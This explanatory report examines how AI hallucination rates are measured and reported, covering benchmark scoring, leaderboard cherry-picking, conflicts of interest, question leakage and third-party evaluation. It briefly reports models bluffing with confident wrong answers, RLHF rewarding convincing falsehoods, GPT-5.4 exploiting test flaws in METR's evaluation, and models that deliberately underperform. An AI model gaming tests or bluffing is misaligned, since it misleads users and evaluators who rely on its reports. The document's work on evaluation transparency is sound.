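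**Grader.** Some graders miss more errors than others. Suppose 10% of a model's replies were unsupported. If the graders missed errors as often as they did on FACTS Grounding, the measured rate would be about 4.4% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the grader and about 6.8% with GPT-4o, ignoring any good replies they wrongly rejected. That gap is slightly larger than the revision to Astra's rate.

**Denominator.** Even if everything else is the same, one developer may divide errors by all questions and another by attempted questions.

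OpenAI advises against comparing safety scores from different system cards because its graders, test questions and policies change over time. Comparisons between two different companies' figures are even less reliable.

### Reporting accuracy without the errors

A developer can also use a public benchmark and report only the most flattering part of the result. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it cited a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, up from about 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as evidence of progress on factual accuracy. The score would be the same whether the model said "I don't know" to all of the other 28% of questions or made up an answer to every one.

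Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA's grading to separate wrong answers from abstentions. When Kalai and colleagues ran the original SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, the model got 71% of the questions right and 28% wrong, so it abstained on only about 1%.

The F-score that Wei and colleagues proposed is nearly equal to accuracy for a model that answers almost everything. Gemini 3 Pro's would have been about 71, so switching to it wouldn't have helped much here. The net score of 43 makes the errors visible, as would publishing the shares of wrong and unattempted answers alongside accuracy.

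### Special versions for a leaderboard

Sometimes the model with the published score isn't the one people can use. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous replies. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the Arena score of an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, which ranked second. The version Meta released to the public later entered the same ranking at 32nd.

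Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted its results. But Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to *The Benchmark Trap*, LeCun added that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. So each score could be real even though no single model achieved them all.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on the Arena before Llama 4's release. The Arena let developers test versions privately and publish only the scores they wanted. Choosing the best of many scores raises the published result even if no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points above their true level on average.

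The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and replied that it isn't unfair to one developer if another chooses to submit more models. That may be true of access, but the published score is still biased. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, so they had a conflict of interest too. However, the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate a model's performance, regardless of who conducted the study.

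A developer could do the same with a private hallucination test by trying many versions of a model and announcing the one with the lowest hallucination rate. Releasing that version would avoid the problem with Llama 4, but its hallucination rate would probably be higher on new questions.

### Questions to ask before comparing two rates

Two rates aren't comparable if they count different kinds of error or use different denominators. Differences on the other points make a small gap between two rates hard to interpret.

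1. Does the rate count false facts, claims that a source doesn't support, or false statements about the model's own abilities?
2. Is it a share of all questions, attempted questions, failures or individual claims, and how many questions did the model decline?
3. How many questions were there, and what is the margin of error?
4. Where did the questions come from, and did the developer choose them because earlier models had failed on them?
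5. Which version of the model did the developer test, and can customers use it?
6. Did both models have the same reasoning effort, tools, instructions and limits?
7. How many runs or versions did the developer try, and is the figure an average or the best result?
8. Who graded the answers, and how often does that grader miss an error?
9. Has the developer revised the figure since publishing it, and did it explain why?
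10. Has anyone outside the company repeated the test?

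## Judging a developer's proposal to change the scoring

Developers also propose changes to how benchmarks are scored. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the prompt. Most of them have worked at OpenAI, which has a stake in how models rank. That is a reason to check their argument, but it doesn't refute it. The validity of their proof that guessing maximises accuracy doesn't depend on who wrote it. But they also had to decide which benchmarks to survey and how to explain who causes hallucinations, and an interest can affect such decisions without anyone noticing. An evaluator can use the five steps below to check any reform proposed by an interested party.

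### Step 1: State the interest

According to the declaration in the Nature paper, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang work or have worked at OpenAI. Zhang is now at Isara Laboratories. Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology declares no competing interests.

The declaration names OpenAI as the employer but doesn't explain how the company could gain. OpenAI would benefit if the new scoring moved its models up the rankings, or if people came to blame benchmarks for hallucinations instead of the companies that train the models. These possibilities need separate checks, because a rule that doesn't raise OpenAI's ranking could still help its reputation. The declaration also doesn't mention shares, which former employees may keep.

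Vempala has an academic interest in the theory being right, since he and Kalai published an earlier version of it in 2024. Most researchers have the same interest in their own theories, and it is unrelated to OpenAI's sales. But it means that a co-author from outside the company does not replace an independent check.

The whole proposal survives this step, because stating an interest only shows what to check.

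### Step 2: Rescore published results

The next step is to apply the proposed rule to existing results and see which developers' models rise in the rankings. AA-Omniscience is useful for this because it reports both accuracy and net score.

| Date | Highest accuracy | Highest net score | OpenAI's best place, by accuracy and by net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 and Grok 4, 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Joint first, then second |
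| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | First, then third |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Behind Anthropic, then first |

When the benchmark launched, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so the penalty lowered its net score to about −10. Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released the week before, second on net score. GPT-5.5 later led on accuracy but came third in Artificial Analysis' net score ranking, with 20 points. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) still used GPT-5.5 to represent OpenAI in June, three weeks after the OpenAI researchers' paper appeared in Nature's print edition. The researchers therefore argued for penalties at about the time when a penalty would have moved their company out of first place.

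By September, the penalty was helping OpenAI. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra was 4 percentage points more accurate and had a hallucination rate of 51% rather than 92%. Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Astra, but Astra scored one point higher on Artificial Analysis' net score.

Anyone who rescores results has to check what each percentage is a share of. A blog post by Live in the Future criticised GPT-5.5 for giving about 1.51 false answers for every correct one. That figure is its hallucination rate (86%) divided by its accuracy (57%), but the 86% is a share only of the questions it did not answer correctly. GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, which is 0.65 false answers for every correct one.

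The effect on OpenAI's newest model is unclear. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy and has a hallucination rate of 59%. The article doesn't give its net score. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 at its high reasoning setting, so GPT-6.2 Astra would need an accuracy above about 71% to beat it:

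accuracy − 0.59 × (100 − accuracy) > 54

Larger penalties would clearly favour Google. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly at that setting and had a hallucination rate of 11%. It therefore got about 4.6% of all questions wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy can't be above about 77%, because three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places. Even at 77%, it would have got 13.6% wrong. The two scores would then be:

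- Carbon: 58 − 4.6L
- GPT-6.2 Astra: at most 77 − 13.6L

Carbon leads when the penalty is above about 2.1. Kalai and colleagues tested penalties of 1, 3 and 9. At 3 or 9, OpenAI's best model would currently score below Google's.

These calculations use answers from models that weren't told the penalty. Telling them could change the ranking, and in Kalai and colleagues' experiment it helped GPT-5 more than Gemini 3 Pro. Models that guess a lot have more to gain from being told. If benchmarks are going to penalize OpenAI's models at all, the company therefore has some reason to prefer open rubrics. However, Grok 4 gained even more and overtook GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro came first under every scoring rule.

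The paper's best-known example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. Penalising errors helps the newer model, so the example also publicises OpenAI's progress. Comparing GPT-5 with Claude 4.1 Opus would have illustrated the same point about accuracy but made OpenAI look worse.

Penalising errors passes this check, since its effect on OpenAI's ranking reversed within a year. But a developer shouldn't choose the size of the penalty for a public leaderboard, because raising it from 1 to 3 can change which company ranks first. Kalai and colleagues avoid much of this problem by recommending a range of penalties.

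### Step 3: List the proposer's choices

The choice of evidence can also bias a proposal. According to the paper's list of contributions, Kalai and Zhang chose the benchmarks for the survey, while Kalai and Nachum designed the experiments. The experiments used OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader.

Kalai and Zhang selected the ten benchmarks from four leaderboards, which limited their freedom to pick convenient cases, though they still chose the leaderboards. None of the ten is an OpenAI benchmark, so the survey criticises only other people's tests. The paper does note that people often use accuracy as the headline score for SimpleQA, an OpenAI test, although its designers intended otherwise. That criticism is fair, but the example cited for it is the Gemini 3 announcement from Google, an OpenAI competitor.

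Possible bias in the grader, GPT-4.1, matters less here because the experiment mainly compares each model with and without a technique for reducing hallucinations, and both scores start from the same two answers per question. If GPT-4.1 favoured OpenAI's writing style, it could distort a comparison between GPT-5 and Gemini. But a general preference for one company's answers can't easily explain why the technique lowered accuracy for all four companies' models.

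The choice of technique is more important. Kalai and colleagues say they chose it for its simplicity, but it also suits their argument because it can lower ordinary accuracy but never raise it. Other improvements can reduce errors without losing correct answers. Web search often does, and GPT-6 Astra had both a lower hallucination rate and higher accuracy than its predecessor. Astra might have scored slightly higher on accuracy if it had guessed more, so accuracy still rewards guessing. But the experiment doesn't show how often developers have to choose between higher accuracy and fewer hallucinations.

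Several safeguards count in the paper's favour. The code and questions are public, so another group could replace the grader, the questions or the technique at a cost many universities could afford. Nature also had the paper reviewed between 1 July 2025 and 15 April 2026. The researchers ran the four-model experiment in February 2026, so its results can't have been in the first submission. The reviewers are anonymous, so readers can't check whether they had ties to developers.

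Results from outside OpenAI provide a better check. Jha and colleagues, for example, found that changing the training reward makes small models abstain more. But agreement in the literature isn't always independent. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that a "meta-analysis of influential benchmarks" confirms the problem, but all eight benchmarks it lists are in Kalai and colleagues' survey. It also credits the finding to papers from 2023, before one of the eight, Humanity's Last Exam, existed. This looks like the OpenAI researchers' survey repeated with the wrong citations, so it shouldn't count as a second survey.

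The finding that these benchmarks give little or no credit for abstaining still holds, because anyone can check it in their rules. The demonstration that a useful technique can lose under accuracy scoring also holds. The broader claim that reducing hallucinations often lowers accuracy needs evidence from more techniques.

### Step 4: Ask what the framing leaves out

One reader's comment under The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls OpenAI's paper "a giant cope" that blames evaluations instead of the technology. A comment there also objects to attributing the work to "the authors", saying this hides OpenAI's responsibility for how it trained and released its models. The review itself is less critical of the paper, treating it as an implicit admission that hallucinations deserve priority, and says that companies have put competition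 ahead of fixing them.

The critics have a point about the framing. The Nature paper's first diagram divides the making of a chatbot into stages, labelling later training "Aims to reduce hallucination" and evaluation and selection "Rewards guessing". But developers decide which benchmarks to use and what to reward in training, and they select which model to release. Kalai and colleagues write that "scores are effectively optimized throughout LLM development", without saying that companies such as OpenAI do the optimising. However, they attribute hallucination to training objectives, which developers choose, as well as to evaluation.

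The paper also leaves out a way training can encourage bluffing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce the kind they prefer. Kalai and colleagues list this method as an effective remedy for hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* treats it as one of the causes, because people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. *I-CALM* (2026) also cites evidence that it can make models sound more overconfident. The method can both reduce and cause hallucination, since people may penalise an obvious falsehood but reward a convincing one. Changing a public benchmark's scoring wouldn't remove this source of bluffing from a developer's own training.

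OpenAI's models provide a rough test of how free developers are to reduce guessing under existing benchmarks. In September 2025, OpenAI said hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Yet its leading models kept guessing for most of the following year. GPT-6 Astra then guessed far less, although most mainstream benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining.

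OpenAI understood the problem but still released earlier models that guessed. Kalai and colleagues could argue that this supports their theory, because it suggests strong pressure to score well on accuracy, but OpenAI may also have given hallucinations a low priority until 2026. Astra's improvement came after Artificial Analysis had added a hallucination score to its main index, so a modest change in incentives may have helped. Either way, OpenAI didn't have to wait for the whole field to change its tests.

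Developers may also have commercial reasons to avoid abstention. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that OpenAI's solution could ruin ChatGPT as a consumer product. Xing wrote that if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to 30% of queries, users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave. Xing had seen something similar in an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertainty, even when the confident readings were inaccurate.

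Xing's second argument is that a system that compares several possible answers and estimates its confidence in them needs more computing power than one that gives its first answer. This would be expensive for a service with millions of queries a day. It may be worth paying for in medicine, finance or chip design, where errors have serious consequences, but Xing argued that developers mainly prioritise consumer products. On this view, companies would have reason to let their chatbots guess even if every benchmark penalised errors.

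The 30% is only an illustration. Many ChatGPT queries are requests for help with writing or code, or questions about well-known facts, so the share of queries that a model would have to decline isn't the same as the theory's share of facts seen only once.

The computing argument applies to some methods more than others. Kalai and colleagues' technique takes three steps instead of one. A developer can instead do extra training once so that the model abstains in a single reply. GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens per task than GPT-5.6 Sol across Artificial Analysis' main index and hallucinated less on its knowledge test. This comparison doesn't isolate the computing power that abstaining requires, but it shows that a more cautious model need not use more than its predecessor.

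It's harder to say whether consumers would accept such a model. Forlini reported that OpenAI put hallucination rates in Astra's launch post, so OpenAI evidently expected a low rate to help sales. But buyers who like a low advertised rate may still dislike hearing "I don't know". Google's two most cautious models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, were available only to selected users at launch, so their benchmark scores don't show how the general public would react. A developer could test Xing's argument by giving similar users more and less cautious versions of a chatbot and comparing how many return.

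The claim that accuracy scoring encourages guessing still holds after this step, but the suggestion that benchmarks are the main obstacle fails because it gives too little weight to developers' own training and commercial decisions.

### Step 5: Look for support from parties with opposite interests

Support for a scoring change is more convincing when it comes from someone who stands to lose from it. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's use of the net score, but using it probably did Anthropic little harm, because Claude models were doing better on net score than on accuracy at the time.

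Google now has a strong interest in penalties. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's high place in the Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 60 to 59. Their hallucination rates were 11% and 50%, and hallucination rate makes up 5% of the score, so the difference gave Carbon an advantage of about two points. Without it, Opus 5.5 would probably have been ahead. If Google backed heavier penalties today, its support would need the same scrutiny as OpenAI's.

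Artificial Analysis doesn't build models, so the penalty that Jackson and colleagues included in AA-Omniscience is better evidence for the proposal than a developer's support. Still, the company gains attention if people care about its hallucination scores, and it works with developers, including Google DeepMind, which it helped to launch another benchmark in November 2026.

The legal AI company Harvey has a different interest, because lawyers who use its tools need reliable work whichever developer supplies the model. The version of its Legal Agent Benchmark that it built with Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a piece of legal work that contains a serious hallucination. The United Nations University, which doesn't sell a chatbot, also sees benefits in the proposal. Its *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* says the proposal would make scoring rules transparent and could be put into practice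 immediately in existing benchmarks. That is plausible for short questions but too optimistic for long projects.

These groups support penalties for errors more clearly than they support stating the exact penalty in mainstream tests. Some current tests discourage abstention. AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long office projects and makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, lets a model abandon an impossible task, but Artificial Analysis instructs it not to use this option "to escape difficulty" (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). Evaluators have good reason to stop models from giving up too easily, but the instructions include no alternative to submitting work the model is unsure of.

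## Making evaluation transparent and independent

Companies rarely support a scoring change that would hurt them, but evaluators can make a benchmark easier to check, no matter who runs it. They can disclose funding and access, publish prompts and grading rules, keep some questions private, let third parties run the test, keep a version history, and bar companies that sell to developers from scoring those developers. Each safeguard has gaps that the others have to cover.

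### Disclosing money and access

Disclosure lets people take into account interests they wouldn't otherwise know about. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems without knowing that OpenAI was funding the benchmark couldn't do this.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example of how to disclose an interest. The index scores 13 AI companies, including Google, on how much they reveal about their models. A footnote on the first page reports that one of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, started a job at Google in October 2025. It adds that the team had finalised all scores by then, that Klyman took no further part, and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions. Readers learn what the interest was and what the team did about it, but as with any disclosure, they still have to trust that the interest made no difference.

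Contracts can limit what outside assessors disclose about their funding. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that assess its models before release. One excerpt defines "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential information, so an assessor that signed it would apparently need OpenAI's permission to reveal how much it was paid. OpenAI says that it offers all its assessors money or free use of its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This is useful, but readers of an assessor's report also need to know whether that assessor accepted.

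### Publishing prompts and grading rules

An outsider who has the prompt, the scoring rule and the grader's instructions can work out what a hallucination rate means and run the same test on another model. Wan and colleagues checked whether developers publish the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests. They found that companies report many results but often give too little detail to reproduce them.

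The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's replies and the grader's verdicts, and to record the settings and exact model version. If an evaluator publishes these logs, others can recheck the grading without paying to run the models again. Others can't recheck AbstentionBench's grading this way.

Evaluators who publish their rules only with the results could have picked the penalty that puts a particular model first. Preregistering the penalty prevents this, because they can't quietly change it later. As the Network describes preregistration, researchers write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work with the model.

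### Public questions leak and private ones can't be checked

Developers train models on much of the internet, which includes published benchmark questions and their answers. A model that has memorised the answers to a test will give fewer wrong answers on it without getting any better at identifying questions it can't answer. Similarly, a developer could train a model to decline the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, which are all public, and the model might still make up answers to new ones.

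Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a 2023 result as an early sign of leakage. GPT-4 solved all ten older problems it was given from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones, although both sets were among the easiest on the site. Developers could settle such suspicions by reporting how much of a benchmark was in their training data, but Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies did so adequately.

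Private questions are much less likely to leak, but outsiders can't correct the answer key, repeat the test or see whether the questions favour anyone. The questions also don't stay entirely private, because a commercial model usually runs on its developer's servers. Testing it there sends the questions to the developer, which could store them and train on them. Some evaluators get developers to promise not to keep their data, but outsiders can't easily verify that they comply. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators replace hidden questions regularly, generate new ones, or limit how often they use each one.

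Their main proposal is to keep a benchmark's content private and make its design public. Content means the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching replies to answers, and the formula that turns grades into a score. Design means what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. They draw partly on the example of the SAT, an American university admissions test. The College Board keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well SAT scores predict university grades.

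Truong and colleagues also rate four technology benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Privacy of content | Openness of design | Trust in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test | Medium to high | Moderate | High |
| Scale AI's SEAL | High | Low to moderate | Moderate |
| Stanford's HELM | Low | High | High |
| Chatbot Arena | Medium to high | Moderate | Medium to high |

None of the four combines highly private content with a highly open design. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and most of the researchers work at Stanford, which created HELM.

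For abstention, the proposal doesn't make clear whether the error penalty would be public. Truong and colleagues define the scoring formula, which includes the penalty, as private content. They repeat this when discussing Chatbot Arena, arguing that a public formula encourages developers to optimise for it. Yet elsewhere they say that scoring criteria and methods should be published. If the penalty stayed secret, evaluators couldn't state it in the prompt, and readers couldn't tell whether a score of 40 was good.

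Truong and colleagues cite an economic model of a similar problem, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer. In it, an employer rewards several kinds of work and tells the worker that one of two sets of weights will apply, chosen at random. The worker then risks losing reward by neglecting any of the tasks. Random weights can work better than any announced set if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks suit them.

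A hallucination benchmark could use the same idea. The evaluator could announce that the penalty will be either 1 or 9, draw one at random for each question, and state it in the prompt. Developers couldn't train for a single confidence threshold, but readers of the results would still know how each answer was scored. Only the questions and answers would have to be secret. This scheme resembles the random thresholds suggested in OpenAI's 2025 preprint.

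### What a correlation of 0.991 rules out

AA-Omniscience has both public and private questions, which lets evaluators check for leaks. Models that trained on the public questions should do better on those than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on the two sets when it launched version 1.1 in October 2026. The correlation was 0.991, where 1 would mean scores on one set perfectly predict scores on the other. On average, the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

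This rules out the possibility that most models have a large advantage on the public questions. It also means that testing a new model on the public questions alone should give roughly the same score as the private ones would. And it is some evidence that Artificial Analysis didn't choose private questions that favour one developer, because that developer's models would then have done noticeably better on the private set.

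The check is much less informative about any single model. If one model had gained 10 points from seeing the public questions, the average difference across 86 models would have changed by only 0.12 points. The correlation wouldn't reveal the gain either, because a correlation of 0.991 leaves a typical scatter of about √(1 − 0.991²), or 13%, of the spread between models. If the standard deviation of the scores was 30 points, a model could easily score 4 points higher on one set than its score on the other set would predict. A difference that size could change the order of a leaderboard where the top models are one or two points apart.

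The check also would not detect a leak of both sets. Artificial Analysis has to send the private questions to developers' servers too, and a developer that trained on everything it received would improve on both sets. The correlation would also stay high if both sets shared a fault, such as a grader biased towards one company's style.

Version 1.1 left out the questions published with the first version, so its public questions had probably been public for little or no time when Artificial Analysis ran the check. That left them little chance to leak. The result therefore shows mainly that the two sets are about equally difficult, which makes it a good baseline. If newer models start to do better on the public set than on the other over the next year, leakage will be the likely reason.

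### Letting third parties run the test

When a third party runs a test, the developer can't choose the best of several runs or revise a result without explanation, as OpenAI did with Astra's hallucination rate. Third parties may also be more willing to lower a score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Initial results suggested that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. METR's reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

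But third parties depend on developers for access, especially before a model's release. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its contract excerpts treat the output of unreleased models as confidential, so an assessor who found a high hallucination rate a week before launch would need written approval to publish it. One excerpt exempts research based on models already available to the public.

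OpenAI does give such approval, and lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after its review. Readers can't know what these reports would have contained without the review, or whether there were others OpenAI didn't approve. An evaluator who waits for the launch and pays for access like any other customer doesn't need this approval, but by then the press has already reported the developer's own figures.

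Governments can also run tests. In NIST's face recognition test, companies submit their algorithms and NIST runs them on images the companies never see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the agency has started a similar programme for AI models, called AITE, which also withholds the test data from developers. AITE will begin with models that interpret both images and text, so it may not cover factual questions like those in SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience for some time.

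### Keeping a version history

A version history lets readers see when a score changed because the test did. The Network recommends three-part version numbers. The first part changes when evaluators significantly redesign the test, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. AA-Omniscience lost half its questions and got a new grader, which by this standard is a bigger change than "1.1" implies. But Artificial Analysis shows models' scores on both versions side by side, which helps readers more than a different version number would.

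Even a careful history of the benchmark doesn't record changes to the model. The Network warns that the company running a model may serve a compressed or wrongly configured copy that has the same name but can perform worse. Evaluators should record which company served the model. If their score differs from the developer's, they have to find out why before trusting either, since the developer's may be wrong.

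### Separating sellers from scorers, and degrees of independence

A company that sells data to AI developers and also ranks their models has a reason to please them. Separating the two businesses removes that reason, but nearly every evaluator still gets money, tests or access from someone with an interest in the results.

Artificial Analysis runs some tests made by the developers it ranks, including OpenAI's GDPval and HealthBench and a Google DeepMind benchmark for reading drawings and scans. It also runs tests from Surge AI and Handshake AI, which sell training data to developers. By running the tests itself, Artificial Analysis guards against misreported scores, but it doesn't remove any bias in how the companies chose the tasks.

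Artificial Analysis also seems to rely on developers for access to some models. Its charts label certain models "No publicly available API", so ordinary customers can't connect their software to them. Artificial Analysis presumably needed the developers' help to test these. A developer could withhold that help after a bad result, which would be a setback for a site that wants to publish scores on launch day. The results page for AA-Omniscience doesn't include information about who funds the company or whether any of the developers it ranks are paying customers.

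Vectara publishes a leaderboard of how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise documents. It also sells software that answers questions from a company's own documents, so it benefits commercially when businesses worry about hallucination. This interest could affect how strictly Vectara defines a hallucination, though it gives Vectara no reason to favour one large developer over another. Vectara also built the model that does the grading, so an outside check of that model would be particularly useful.

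Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks the public for donations and has pages about its funding and independence on its website. The first thing to check there is whether any AI developer donates to it. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises a public test that others can audit. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day and score the replies for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

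Full Fact published the first results in October 2026, in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Over ten weeks, people marked chatbots' replies to 22 questions on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

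Full Fact published the questions and its own model answers, so anyone can dispute its verdicts. But developers can see them too, and Full Fact plans more reports over the coming year. If it keeps the same 22 questions, a developer could fix its chatbot's answers to those without improving anything else. The test is also too small to distinguish similar chatbots, because each question is 4.5% of it. But repeating the questions daily can show that a chatbot changes its answer from one day to the next, which a single run of 3,000 questions can't.

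**Academic groups** usually have nothing to sell, but testing costs money. Some researchers rely on free credits from developers, who can stop providing them. Wan and colleagues' index includes an item on whether a company explains how outsiders can get these credits. A university can avoid relying on credits when testing short factual questions, since the four-model experiment by Kalai and colleagues cost less than $3,000, but long projects with many steps cost far more. Researchers may also hope to work for the companies they study, as the footnote about Google illustrates.

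According to Full Fact, the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC that auditors can't be people embedded in the AI companies. That standard is low, since all four kinds of evaluator meet it. A more useful test is what a developer could take away from an evaluator after a bad result. Full Fact and a university that funds its own work probably have the least to lose, provided that no developer funds them. An assessor under contract to test an unreleased model may lose both its income and its access.

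### What existing guidance leaves out

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state what claim their test supports and to describe the tasks, the exact system tested, and the time or computing power allowed. It also asks them to report how they checked for distortions, such as leaked questions, faulty problems, or a model that deliberately does badly. Three months later, OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave almost none of this information for the internal hallucination benchmark.

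The playbook discusses refusals only as an effect of safeguards that can hide a model's capabilities. It has no advice on scoring a model that declines because it doesn't know. Much of it is about getting the strongest performance out of a model, which makes sense for testing whether it could carry out a cyberattack. But for hallucinations, people usually need to know how the model behaves with ordinary settings.

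The playbook also doesn't ask evaluators to disclose their funding, and OpenAI has an interest in the advice. The playbook suggests Codex, OpenAI's software for running AI agents, as one possible common setup for comparing different companies' models on programming tasks. Codex is open source, so others can inspect it, but OpenAI's models may well work better in it than competitors' models do.

NIST published draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The voluntary guidance covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's announcement mentions neither abstention nor conflicts of interest. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers pointed the agency to their work on the reliability of AI agents.

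The Network's guide, which builds on the NIST draft, advises evaluators to pick a measure that suits their purpose, such as average accuracy to gauge typical performance or the worst results to assess risk. This advice would allow a net score, but the guide doesn't call for one or set a rule for scoring abstentions.

Several of the 100 indicators in Wan and colleagues' index would help readers interpret a hallucination rate. They cover the names of outside evaluators, the overlap between training data and tests, and whether the developer keeps a change log. None concerns abstention. Companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers changed many of the indicators between those years, so the drop doesn't reflect only changes in what companies did.

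Even if a developer satisfied every indicator in the index and its evaluators followed both OpenAI's playbook and the Network's guide, they could still publish only the model's accuracy, without reporting how many questions it declined.

### A disclosure form for a hallucination benchmark

The form below covers that information as well as funding and access, and is filled in for AA-Omniscience v1.1. "Gap" marks anything missing from the benchmark's own results page, even if Artificial Analysis gives it in another document, because many readers will see only that page.

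| Item | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Missing from the results page |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 1.1, October 2026 | |
| Owner | Artificial Analysis, which doesn't build models | |
| Funding | Not stated | **Gap:** who pays for the benchmark |
| Ties to tested developers | Runs other tests created by OpenAI and Google DeepMind | **Gap:** whether any tested developer is a customer |
| Error counted | A wrong answer to a factual question | |
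| Number of questions | 3,000 | **Gap:** the number |
| Author of the questions | For version 1, an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, with human review | **Gap:** who or what wrote the questions added in 1.1 |
| Access to the questions | Some public, the rest private | **Gap:** the size of each set |
| Prompt | In version 1, told the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer | **Gap:** the current prompt |
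| Scoring | Correct 1, wrong −1, partly correct or unanswered 0 | **Gap:** the exact points |
| Is the model told the penalty? | Not in version 1 | **Gap:** whether this has changed |
| Denominator of the hallucination rate | All questions not answered correctly | |
| Coverage | Readers can estimate it from accuracy and net score | **Gap:** the share of questions attempted |
| Grader | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | **Gap:** its name, and how often it agrees with people |
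| Access to the models | Includes some with no public API | **Gap:** how Artificial Analysis got access to these |
| Check for leaks | Correlation of 0.991 between public and private scores at launch | **Gap:** an updated figure for newer models |
| Changes since the last version | Removed questions that had become too easy; compares scores on both versions | **Gap:** the change of grader |
| Repetition by outsiders | Possible with the public questions only | **Gap:** any outside check of the private questions |
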